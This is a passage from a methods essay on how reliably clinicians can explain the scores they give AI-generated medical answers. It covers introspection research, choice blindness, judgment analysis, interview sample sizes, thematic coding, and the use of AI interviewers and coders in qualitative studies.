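In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for. In their model, people can report what they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. A little later, they may still retrieve it from long-term memory if the question prompts them well. If they never paid attention to something, they have nothing to retrieve and can only guess.

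The two papers interpret a classic experiment by Maier differently. People had to reach two hanging cords, and the solution was to tie a weight to one and swing it. When they were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said this hint had helped. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people have poor insight into their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps mentioned the hint. Those who did not mention it said the solution had come to them all at once, so they may have had no intermediate thoughts to report.

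With practice, people stop thinking through the steps of a task and simply recognize what to do. This is awkward for studies that recruit experts, because a senior cardiologist who sees at a glance that an answer is dangerous may be less able to explain how she knew than a student who worked through it line by line.

Ericsson and Simon also criticize the questions in many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. Some asked people why they had behaved differently from others, but nobody can remember making a comparison she never made. Others asked how people would have reacted in different circumstances, or asked for a general account of many separate decisions. Interviewers of clinicians can easily make the same mistakes:

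- "Why did you score this lower than the other physicians did?" The physician did not know their scores at the time.
- "Would you have given it a 4 if the warning had come first?" She never read that version.
- "How do you usually judge safety?" She has to summarize dozens of judgments, and may describe how she thinks a good physician would judge.

Such questions can still produce useful ideas, but the answers are theories. The sample protocol's question about the smallest change that would have raised a score is also hypothetical, so researchers should treat the answer as a prediction to test.

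Asking for reasons can also change the judgments. Ericsson and Simon describe a study by Baranowski in which psychologists made two series of clinical judgments, and some had to explain their thinking and answer questions about it during the second. A statistical model of the judgments carried over less well from one series to the other for these psychologists than for those who worked in silence, which suggests that they had begun to weigh the information differently. Those who explained their thinking also took two or three times as long. Their explanations may have accurately described how they judged while explaining, but not how they normally judged.

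Nisbett and Wilson and their critics agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, how they evaluate it, and some of the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often cannot report more than that. On either view, a physician can probably report that she read the last line of an answer and felt alarmed. But she cannot tell from memory whether that line lowered her rating by two points, because that is a claim about cause and effect.

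### Defending a choice one did not make

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap what a person chose for an alternative, then ask why they chose it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

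Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted what they said in later interviews. Their explanations for choices they had not made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for real ones. Some praised a feature that appeared only in the face they had rejected. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by mentioning a smile while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) found similar results for the taste of jam and the smell of tea, with people detecting no more than a third of the swaps.

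The closest parallel to interviewing raters is an experiment with numerical scores in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014). In it, 88 people rated 20 faces on a ten-point scale and then explained some of their ratings. The researchers had changed three of the ratings they presented by three points, and participants missed nearly 41% of these changes. After a short interval, the researchers told participants that some ratings had been changed and asked them to recall the originals. Participants gave the false rating in only 3% of cases, so most had not come to believe it was their own.

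In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that many people who accept a swap notice it and keep quiet. They tested 64 people on a computer, first with photographs of various subjects and then with faces. After the task, participants often identified swaps they had not mentioned earlier. Their pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, as pupils do when people are surprised, whether or not they reported the swap.

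Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect the swaps. The later reports support this claim, but a pupil can react to something the person has not consciously noticed. Also, only 11 people in the first experiment had swaps that they did not report at the time or afterward, so there is little pupil data for those cases.

If Grassi and colleagues are right, choice blindness reflects politeness or reluctance to challenge an experimenter more than poor self-knowledge. This is still a problem for interviewers, because a clinician who suspects that the researcher has misread her score may defend the misread score anyway. To reduce this risk, the interviewer can tell her that records sometimes contain mistakes and ask, "Is this the score you meant to give?" before asking about her reasons.

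### Comparing stated weights with fitted weights

Choice-blindness experiments test explanations of single choices. Judgment analysis tests a clinician's account of how she judges over a long series of cases. Each case consists of the same pieces of information, or cues, with different values. For example, a doctor might judge the heart disease risk of 100 invented patients, each described by age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking. Researchers then use regression to estimate how her judgments change with each cue:

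judgment = constant + b₁ × cue 1 + b₂ × cue 2 + … + error

Once the researchers have put all the cues on a common scale, the b values are the clinician's fitted weights. They also ask her how important each cue was to get her stated weights. If she calls age and smoking equally important, but the fitted weight for age is five times as large, her account does not match her judgments.

The equation describes the pattern in her judgments, whether or not she does the arithmetic in her head. The simplest version also assumes that a good value on one cue can make up for a bad value on another, so it would misdescribe a doctor who never prescribes a drug to patients allergic to it, however strong the reasons for using it.

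Most of the early studies involved clinical psychologists or stockbrokers. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein, who found serious discrepancies between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that nearly all the studies found some correspondence, since they had seen so little accurate self-reporting elsewhere. But they suspected that the psychologists could have stated the same weights before seeing any cases, by recalling their training. They recommended also asking people for their weights in advance, or for the weights of an average colleague, and checking whether a person's account of her own judgments predicts those judgments any better than these weights do.

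### Harries's studies of British family doctors

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, applied the method to family doctors. In the first study, doctors rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to prescribe a drug to each of a series of invented patients. Thirty-three doctors considered drugs that lower blood fats such as cholesterol, 34 considered drugs to prevent migraine, and 12 considered hormone replacement therapy. In a later study, 36 doctors judged the risk of heart disease in 100 invented patients and how likely they would be to prescribe each patient a drug to lower blood fats. The doctors had 12 or 13 cues about each patient and rated the importance of each cue after making their judgments. Harries fitted a separate equation for each doctor.

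On average, only about four of the 12 or 13 cues detectably influenced a doctor's judgments. Harries counted a cue as used if its fitted weight differed significantly from zero, so smaller effects may have been missed. The doctors' stated weights matched the fitted weights moderately well, but the doctors tended to overrate the importance of certain cues.

The doctors' stated policies (their whole sets of weights) also resembled one another more than their fitted policies did. Harries found some support for the idea that doctors describe an ideal way of deciding, and people with similar training are likely to have similar ideals. If clinicians who rate AI answers also describe an ideal, they will seem to agree more in interviews than they do in their scores. This is a particular problem when researchers use interviews to explain disagreement, because an account that any colleague could have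 given does not explain why one rater differs from the rest. However, the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study described different outlooks, so they were not all describing the same ideal.

Harries considered whether doctors know their real policies but cannot put them into words, in which case they might still recognize them. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes a test in which 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policies from sets that also included other doctors'. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated than the one produced by regression. The stated policies may have been too similar to tell apart, which could explain why the doctors did not recognize their own statements more easily.

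In the most informative study, thirty doctors made prescribing judgments on a computer that displayed a cue only if they asked for it, which recorded what they looked at. The cues they requested most often were similar to the ones they had rated as important, but both differed from the cues that influenced their judgments. The doctors seem to have known what they paid attention to and mistaken it for what influenced them. This fits Ericsson and Simon's model well, since they expect people to be able to report what they attend to.

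A doctor can have good reason to consider a cue that has little measurable influence on her decisions. She may check every patient's record for allergies and then prescribe as usual, because hardly anyone has the relevant allergy. In a model fitted to her decisions on 100 patients, the allergy cue would have almost no weight, yet she is right to call it important. A cue can also have little weight because its effects cancel out. Harries found that doctors prescribed only to patients they considered at high risk, but that smoking led some doctors not to prescribe to patients in this group. If smoking also raised a doctor's estimate of the risk, it would have pushed her decision in both directions, and its overall weight could be small even though she thought about it carefully.

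Mehdizadeh (2011), in *Doctors' Clinical Decision Making*, also concluded that doctors had limited explicit insight into their reasoning, including what biases it. That conclusion came from interviews, with no series of judgments to check them against. A doctor who says little about her biases may be unaware of them or may not want to discuss them with a researcher.

### Stated and fitted weights for AI diagnoses

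*Do I Trust the AI?*, a study by a team at ShanghaiTech University and collaborators, comes closest to applying judgment analysis to AI text. Senior physicians wrote nine clinical cases in areas such as neurology, cardiology and orthopedics. For each case, three physicians and six language models each questioned a simulated patient, made a diagnosis and proposed treatment. The researchers edited the resulting nine analyses per case into a uniform style.

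Eleven physicians then examined the analyses while thinking aloud and gave semi-structured interviews. The researchers derived seven dimensions from what they said:

- how logically the analyst had questioned the patient (inquiry logic)
- accuracy of the diagnosis
- coverage of the diagnosis, including secondary conditions and complications
- soundness of the reasoning
- appropriateness of the treatment
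- coverage of the treatment
- clinical acceptability, an overall judgment of whether the analysis would be acceptable and usable in practice

The interviewees considered a correct diagnosis most important. One said that "getting the diagnosis right is the most important" and that even the clearest questioning would not help if the diagnosis was wrong. Another said that other factors "become meaningless" without a correct diagnosis, and considered the treatment plan less critical because it usually follows from the diagnosis.

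The researchers recruited 37 new physicians for the second phase. Each took at least one group of three related cases, scored every analysis from 1 to 5 on the seven dimensions, and ranked the nine analyses of each case from best to worst. The researchers estimated how strongly each dimension score predicted the rank. The coefficients were negative because the best rank is 1, so the table gives their absolute values.

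| Dimension | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Inquiry logic | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Soundness of reasoning | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Coverage of treatment | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Coverage of diagnosis | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Appropriateness of treatment | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The study was not designed to test physicians' insight into their own judgments, and there are several reasons not to conclude that they say diagnosis comes first but actually care more about acceptability and good questioning. The low weights for treatment match what one interviewee said.

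The interviews and the rankings came from different people. The 37 raters may have held different views from the 11 interviewees, and nobody asked the raters for their weights.

The second coefficient, for inquiry logic, is 0.08 higher than the third, for diagnostic accuracy. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.11, so their order could also easily be due to chance. The coefficient for acceptability is 0.22 higher than the one for accuracy, a difference of about two standard errors.

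The dimensions overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The correlation was 0.76 between scores for diagnostic accuracy and soundness of reasoning, and 0.83 between scores for the two treatment dimensions. When two scores rise and fall together, the data provide little information about which one affected the rank, so the model may split the effect between them almost arbitrarily.

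Clinical acceptability causes a bigger problem because it is an overall judgment that the researchers used to predict another overall judgment. An analysis with a dangerous misdiagnosis is not acceptable in practice, so part of the effect of accuracy should pass through the acceptability score. The coefficient of 0.36 for accuracy leaves that part out, because it measures only what accuracy adds among analyses with the same scores for acceptability and the other dimensions. If each extra point for accuracy raised acceptability by half a point, a figure invented for illustration, the full effect of accuracy would be 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.58, or 0.65, which is larger than the coefficient of 0.58 for acceptability.

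The raters could also see reference answers beside each analysis. They could therefore check a diagnosis without working it out themselves, which they could not do in a clinic. It is unclear from the study whether this made accuracy more prominent in their rankings or let them check accuracy quickly and focus on the questioning.

In Harries's studies, the cues were facts about invented patients, which a doctor's opinion could not change. Here the same physicians supplied both the dimension scores and the ranks. A physician who liked an analysis overall may have raised its score for inquiry logic to match, as the students did with the teacher's accent. The coefficient would then partly reflect how her overall impression affected the score.

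The researchers could not explain 65.5% of the variance in one part of their analysis, and they suggest that raters' thinking styles or experience may account for some of it. This figure is a share of the variance that remained after the model had taken the dimension scores into account, so it does not mean that the scores explained only a third of the rankings. In a separate test, a model based on the seven scores correctly predicted which of two analyses a physician would rank higher 86% of the time.

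Even precise coefficients could not fully test the interviewees' claim that good questioning does not help when the diagnosis is wrong. The claim makes the effect of questioning depend on accuracy, which a single weight for each dimension cannot represent. The researchers could test it by checking whether inquiry logic predicts rank among analyses with low accuracy scores. If it does not, the physicians' rankings support the claim, whichever dimension has the larger coefficient overall.

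### A dimension that matters but has almost no fitted weight

Suppose a clinician divides 100 points among three dimensions by importance, giving 40 to safety, 30 to accuracy and 30 to clarity. She then scores four AI answers from 0 to 100 on each dimension and overall. To make the example as favorable to her as possible, suppose her overall scores follow these weights exactly.

| | Safety | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall |
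|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90.4 |
| Answer 2 | 89 | 90 | 50 | 77.6 |
| Answer 3 | 89 | 50 | 90 | 77.6 |
| Answer 4 | 91 | 50 | 50 | 66.4 |

Researchers usually report standardized weights, which depend on how much each dimension varies:

standardized weight = points per unit × standard deviation of the dimension / standard deviation of the overall score

The standard deviation is 1 for the safety scores, 20 for both the accuracy and clarity scores, and about 8.5 for the overall scores. The standardized weight is therefore 0.4 × 1 / 8.5, or about 0.05, for safety, and 0.3 × 20 / 8.5, or about 0.71, for accuracy and for clarity. This makes safety look nearly irrelevant, even though the clinician considers it the most important dimension and scored accordingly. Its weight is low because all four answers were about equally safe, so safety contributed little to the differences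 in their overall scores.

If the safety scores had been 90 and 50 instead of 91 and 89, their standard deviation would also have been 20. The standardized weight for safety would then have been about 0.69, and the weights for accuracy and clarity about 0.51, with no change in the clinician's rule.

Unstandardized weights would correctly be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in this example, but only because the clinician makes no errors. Real scores contain noise, and when safety hardly varies, even a little noise can make its estimated weight far too high, far too low or negative.

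This could easily happen with real chatbots. In Jafari and colleagues' study, most average scores for harm were high, so harm could have had a small fitted weight even for the psychiatrist who put safety first. Before concluding that a clinician lacks insight, researchers should check how much the scores on each dimension varied. If the answers were all similarly safe, the researchers can add some that are deliberately unsafe.

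Clinicians' answers also depend on how the question is worded. A clinician could correctly reply "extremely" when asked "How important is safety?" and "hardly at all" when asked "How much did safety affect the scores you gave these 20 answers?" The first question is about a principle, while the second is about what the clinician did in the past hour.

### Checking a clinician's account

The easiest precaution is to ask soon after scoring. The interviewer can interrupt the clinician after a few randomly chosen answers and ask first what she noticed, which she is most likely to remember, and then how it affected her score. The interruptions should come without warning so that she does not prepare explanations as she scores. Even then, she may be wrong about why she gave a score, as the shoppers were when they explained their choice of stockings on the spot.

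A stronger check extends the matched pair by changing one feature in some of the answers a clinician has scored, then having her score them all again. Suppose she says she takes off about two points when a warning comes late. Researchers could take 20 answers that end with a warning, move the warning to the first line in a random half of them, and ask her to rescore all 20 a few weeks later. The unedited half is needed because scores can drift between sessions. If the edited answers rise by an average of 0.9 points and the unedited ones by 0.2, moving the warning raised her scores by about 0.7 points. The warning's position did affect her scores, but by less than she said.

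The same method can test a feature the clinician says is irrelevant, such as whether an answer follows an excellent or a poor one. People rarely suspect such influences, so an interview is unlikely to reveal them.

Researchers can also have clinicians predict their own scores from short descriptions of the answers, such as "accurate, names no source, warning in the last line". The clinicians should not read the full answers while predicting, because they would then be scoring them twice. Later, they would score the full answers in a different order and without the descriptions.

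Nisbett and Wilson's test requires a comparison with an outsider, so a colleague with similar training should predict the clinician's scores from the same descriptions. Suppose the clinician's own predictions miss her actual scores by an average of 0.5 points, her colleague's also miss by 0.5, and guessing her average score every time misses by 0.9. Her account predicts her scores better than her average does, so a team could reasonably use it to improve a rubric. But her colleague predicted them equally well, so the account probably reflects what clinicians like her generally believe. If her colleague had missed by 0.8 instead, researchers would have better grounds for using her interview to explain why her scores differ from everyone else's.

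## What a small set of interviews can establish

Studies that pair scores with interviews usually involve only a few clinicians, such as the seven physicians in the diabetes study or the three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies. Samples this small can support some conclusions but are far too small for others.

### Four claims

Suppose three of seven physicians say that a late warning makes an AI answer unsafe. Researchers might draw four conclusions from this, and each needs different evidence.

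| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The view exists | Some physicians object to late warnings | One clear, unprompted statement |
| The view is common | Many physicians object to late warnings | A survey of a representative sample |
| The view explains the scores | Physicians gave lower scores because warnings came late | Scores that rise when researchers move the warning |
| Acting on the view would improve safety | Putting warnings first would prevent harm | A trial of what patients do after reading each version |

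Interviews can establish on their own that a view exists. If one physician objects that warnings come too late, that is reason enough to consider adding late warnings to a rubric, even if nobody else shares the objection. Her answering "yes" to "Did the late warning worry you?" is much weaker evidence than her raising the complaint herself.

Explaining scores is harder, partly because clinicians may misreport their reasons and partly because many explanations can fit the scores of a few raters. Even a blind test, in which an analyst tries to rank the raters by strictness from their transcripts alone, is weak with three psychiatrists, because she has a one in six chance of guessing the order. With seven raters the chance is one in 5,040, so a correct ranking would be unlikely to be luck.

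Physicians could also all agree that warnings belong at the top and still be wrong about the effect on patients. Some patients might stop reading after an alarming first line and miss advice they needed, and interviewing more physicians would not settle whether that happens.

### The arithmetic of small samples

If a share p of clinicians hold a view, and researchers interview n clinicians chosen independently at random, the chance that none of the interviewees holds that view is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a view held by 20% of clinicians, that chance is 0.8⁷, or 21%, with seven interviews and 0.8³, or 51%, with three.

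| Clinicians who hold the view | Missed by 3 interviews | Missed by 7 | Missed by 15 | Interviews needed for a 95% chance of hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1% | Under 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 21% | 4% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 48% | 21% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 70% | 46% | 59 |

These figures apply only if everyone who holds the view mentions it. If only half of them do, a view held by 20% of clinicians is as hard to find as one held by 10%, and seven interviews miss it 48% of the time.

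Unanimous agreement is also less informative than it looks. If 59% of a profession held a view, seven randomly chosen members would all hold it about 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for seven out of seven therefore runs from 59% to 100%. For three out of three, it starts at 29%, and for three out of seven, it runs from 10% to 82%. Real samples are usually even less informative, since physicians from one hospital may agree simply because they follow the same protocols.

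Researchers who only want to know about their own raters don't need the calculation. Only the seven diabetes physicians scored the answers, and all seven were interviewed. The uncertainty arises when someone generalizes from them to other physicians.

Some qualitative researchers reject such calculations. Braun and Clarke, in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, criticized a tool that Fugard and Potts designed to calculate sample sizes from how common a theme is. Their objection is stronger for broad themes, such as "unease about authority", which depend on an analyst's interpretation, than for concrete positions, such as refusing to let a chatbot change insulin doses, which a physician either holds or doesn't.

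### Deciding when to stop

Researchers often justify a small sample by saying that they reached saturation. Braun and Clarke explain in *To saturate or not to saturate?* that the idea comes from grounded theory, a method of building theories from data. Grounded theorists analyze interviews as they go, choose new participants to fill gaps, and stop when they understand their categories well enough to support a theory. Health researchers now usually mean simply that new interviews have stopped producing new information. In *Saturation in qualitative research*, Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017) found four distinct approaches to the concept, so readers learn little from the word alone.

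Guest, Bunce and Johnson's 2006 study is a common source for the idea that 12 interviews are enough. They found 94% of their high-frequency codes in the first six interviews and 97% in the first 12. But high-frequency codes apply to many transcripts, so they were likely to appear early. A code that applies to half of all interviews has a 98% chance of appearing in the first six, while a safety concern that only 5% of clinicians would raise has a 46% chance of appearing in 12. Guest and colleagues warned that their participants were fairly similar and answered similar questions, but many later papers omit the warning. Braun and Clarke found a paper that cited the 2006 study as recommending at least 12 interviews for saturation, which it had not done.

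Hennink and colleagues distinguished hearing about an issue from understanding it. In their 25 interviews, the list of codes stabilized after nine, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand some of the rarer, more abstract issues and never fully understood others. In a review, Wutich, Beresford and Bernard similarly recommend nine interviews to identify themes and 24 to understand their meaning.

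Francis and colleagues proposed conducting ten interviews and then continuing until three in a row add nothing new. Readers can check whether a study followed this rule, but three interviews will miss a view held by 20% of clinicians about half the time.

Braun and Clarke's main criticism is that saturation assumes the transcripts already contain the codes and analysts only have to find them. If analysts instead create codes by interpreting what people said, a new reading is always possible, so there is no natural point at which to stop.

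*Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (Malterud, Siersma and Guassora, 2016) proposed using information power to decide how many participants a study needs. The more relevant information each participant provides, the fewer participants are needed. Information power depends on how narrow the study's aim is, how closely the participants fit that aim, whether the study uses established theory, how good the conversations are, and how the researchers will analyze them. Interviews with seven raters about answers they have just scored have high information power for the question "What did these raters object to?" and much less for "What do physicians want from AI?"

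Information power's main weakness is that it has no threshold. A team that could recruit only five clinicians can nearly always argue afterwards that the conversations were rich. The argument is more convincing if, before recruiting, the team wrote down what would count as enough.

### Two ideas of good coding

*A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) divides thematic analysis into three families. In coding reliability approaches, several people independently apply the same codebook and report how well they agreed. Reflexive thematic analysis, which the 2025 diabetes paper reports using, is Braun and Clarke's own approach, and its codes change as the analyst's interpretation develops. Codebook approaches use a fairly fixed list of codes but do not treat agreement between coders as the main test of quality.

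Supporters of agreement checks argue that these checks make coding more systematic and easier to communicate (*Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, 2020). Reflexive analysts hold that two people can read a passage differently without either being wrong, and that forcing them to agree may discard the more interesting reading.

An agreement figure also depends on how independently the coders worked. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026), one expert coded the transcript of a focus group about a health app and a second reviewed that coding, which produced a kappa of 0.93. Two other analysts, who could not see the experts' work, reached kappas of only 0.25 and 0.42 with the experts' final version.

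The primary care study by Super and colleagues shows what can go wrong when researchers mix approaches. They describe their analysis as reflexive, but also report a codebook, code checking by two students, and data saturation, which they defined as no new codes or themes after 15 interviews. One physician imagined defending himself in court and thought "the textbook says to do this" would earn more sympathy than "ChatGPT told me to do it". One coder might label this "liability" and another "trust in established sources". A coding reliability team would refine its definitions and report the disagreement, while a reflexive analyst might keep both readings and ask why the physician thought of a courtroom. Super and colleagues report no agreement figure and do not explain what happened when the checkers disagreed, so readers cannot tell whether the ten themes are a classification others could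 reproduce or mainly the lead author's interpretation.

Such mixing is common. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, reviewed 20 papers that cited them and found none entirely free of problems. They judged the papers by the standards of their own method, which other researchers need not share. But the choice of method matters in a paired study. A team that reports "three of seven physicians objected to late warnings" should show that a second coder would get the same count. A team that interprets what one psychiatrist meant by "boundaries" needs to explain its reasoning and quote enough of the transcript for readers to be able to disagree with the interpretation.

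### Who takes part and who asks

Clinicians who volunteer for studies of AI may be unusually interested in it. Super and colleagues recruited only users of language models and found most of the Americans through their own contacts. Five of the 15 participants had a significant IT role or specialist knowledge. Recruiting only users suits a study of how they work with AI, but Super and colleagues also cite a British survey in which only 20% of general practitioners used such tools. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* recruited clinicians through mailing lists and word of mouth, which can also favor people with strong opinions. A paired study can reduce the problem by interviewing every rater instead of asking for volunteers among them.

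The choice of interviewer can also affect what clinicians say. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, participants knew that the interviewer was a fellow general practitioner, and two of the 20 had met the interviewer before. A colleague can follow clinical details, but participants may leave out what they expect a colleague to know, or be embarrassed to admit that they never open citations. The problem is bigger when the interviewer built the AI system or wrote the rubric, because clinicians may soften their criticism and the interviewer may mistake a sound objection to the rubric for a failure to understand it. In *Factors Influencing Adoption of Large Language Models in Health Care*, trained research assistants conducted the interviews, and two outside experts reviewed the recordings and transcripts.

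A clinician who knows that AI wrote an answer may explain her score with general beliefs about AI instead of anything in the text. The interviewer can include some answers written by people and reveal who wrote each answer only after she has explained her scores. This helps less when she can recognize AI writing, as the diabetes specialists in Guo and colleagues' study usually could.

Selective quotation is difficult for readers to detect because seven 45-minute interviews contain roughly 40,000 words, of which a paper may print a few hundred. Researchers can guard against it by including a column for contrary evidence in a joint display, choosing quotations before they see the scores, and reporting how many clinicians made each point.

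Translation can alter the strength of a judgment. If a physician's words fall between "unwise" and "dangerous", the translator's choice may determine whether readers see a preference or a safety concern. A second bilingual clinician should check the quotations on which a conclusion depends. Super and colleagues instead required their Dutch participants to speak fluent English, which avoids translation but excludes physicians who are less comfortable in English and may make the others' answers less nuanced.

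### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer could make it affordable to conduct the 59 interviews needed to find a view held by 5% of clinicians. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI interviewer with university students, who discussed times they had needed academic help. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a text chat with an AI or with one of two people who had some interviewing experience.

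| Average per interview | AI interviewer (20 interviews) | Human interviewer (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Total characters from the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Seconds to produce the next question | 3 | 39 |
| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AI collected 65% more text, mostly by asking more questions. The difference in specificity was not statistically significant, but the human interviewers' true advantage could be as large as 0.71 points. Five students skipped 22 of the AI's questions between them, and no one skipped a question from a human interviewer. On the first day the AI repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system.

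Guven and colleagues used a small model that ran on their own computers, and a stronger one would probably do better. Typing put the human interviewers at a disadvantage. But asking students about their own experiences is easier than asking clinicians to explain a score, because an interviewer who hears that an answer "felt unsafe" has to work out which clinical danger to ask about. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommends AI interviewers only for short, focused, low-risk work under human oversight.

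Larger studies are under way. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes 15 studies in which five AI interviewers questioned 450 people, to see whether simulated participants give developers similar results. Larger studies don't remove selection effects, and interviews with 59 AI enthusiasts are still a poor guide to what skeptical physicians think.

### AI coders

Researchers already widely use AI to code qualitative data. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies that used language models for qualitative research. Agreement between models and human coders ranged from 36% to 99%. In one study, the time per transcript fell from 240 minutes to about 12.

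Percent agreement can mislead when codes are rarely applied. In the focus group study by Hill and colleagues, three AI tools decided whether each of ten codes applied to each passage, and agreed with the experts 93.5% of the time. But the experts had applied a code in only 7.8% of these decisions, so a coder who never applied any code would have agreed 92.2% of the time. The tools found only about 30% of the cases the experts had coded. The two human analysts found 34%, so the tools did about as well as the analysts, but both missed most of the cases.

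The tools also generated their own codes and supplied passages as evidence. Only 1.2% of these passages failed to support the code, but the error rate was 12.4% when Hill and colleagues also counted partial matches and remarks by the researchers leading the group, which the tools were not supposed to code.

Models do best with concrete topics. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) reports perfect agreement on whether 23 interview transcripts mentioned three topics, such as consent procedures. Hill and colleagues' tools did much worse on ideas that speakers implied, such as patients' involvement in design.

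For safety research, the more serious risk may be that a model obscures unusual remarks. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model produced fewer and larger themes than a human analyst. If only one physician in seven notices that an answer understates the need to stop a drug before a scan, the model could group her remark under "general caution", and researchers could miss it. They can check for this by reading every passage the model left uncoded or put in its largest themes.

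Using one model for every step of the analysis makes errors harder to notice. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a language model coded the interviews, merged the codes, proposed themes and helped select quotations, and researchers reviewed its output. Quotations that a model picks to illustrate its own themes are weak evidence that the themes are right, so a person should also search the transcripts for remarks that contradict them.

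### What reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines mostly list what researchers should disclose, and following one does not make a study sound. COREQ, a 32-item checklist from 2007, is the best known for interviews. It covers who conducted the interviews, what participants knew about the interviewer, how many people refused to take part and how many people coded the data. It also includes whether the researchers discussed saturation, which is one reason the term appears in reflexive studies where it does not fit. Braun and Clarke wrote separate guidelines, RTARG, to replace COREQ for reflexive analysis. GRAMMS covers mixed-methods research, including how the researchers combined their methods.

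COREQ predates language models. Kempny and colleagues found that 75% of the studies they reviewed reported none of the model's settings, and 13% gave no details of the prompts. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, Frings and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for an extension called COREQ+LLM. According to the project's summary, *COREQ+LLM*, 141 experts are helping to choose its items, which will cover prompts, settings, validation and the model's role in the analysis. Researchers can use *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) for the scored half of a paired study.

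COREQ has no item for reporting a clinician's score beside her comment on the same answer. In a paired study, this would be one of the most useful things to report, because readers could immediately see whether the score and comment are consistent.

### A checklist for readers

1. Do the authors claim that a view exists, that it is common, that it explains the scores, or that acting on it would improve safety? Does their evidence match?
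2. Did the people they interviewed also give the scores?
3. How did they recruit clinicians, and how many declined?
4. Did the interviewer build the system or write the rubric?
5. Did clinicians know which answers came from AI, both when scoring and when explaining their scores?
6. How many clinicians made each point, and does the paper quote anyone who disagreed?
7. Do the authors present their themes as an interpretation or as coding that others could reproduce, and do their checks fit that choice?
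8. If AI asked the questions or coded the transcripts, how often did it miss something that a person found?
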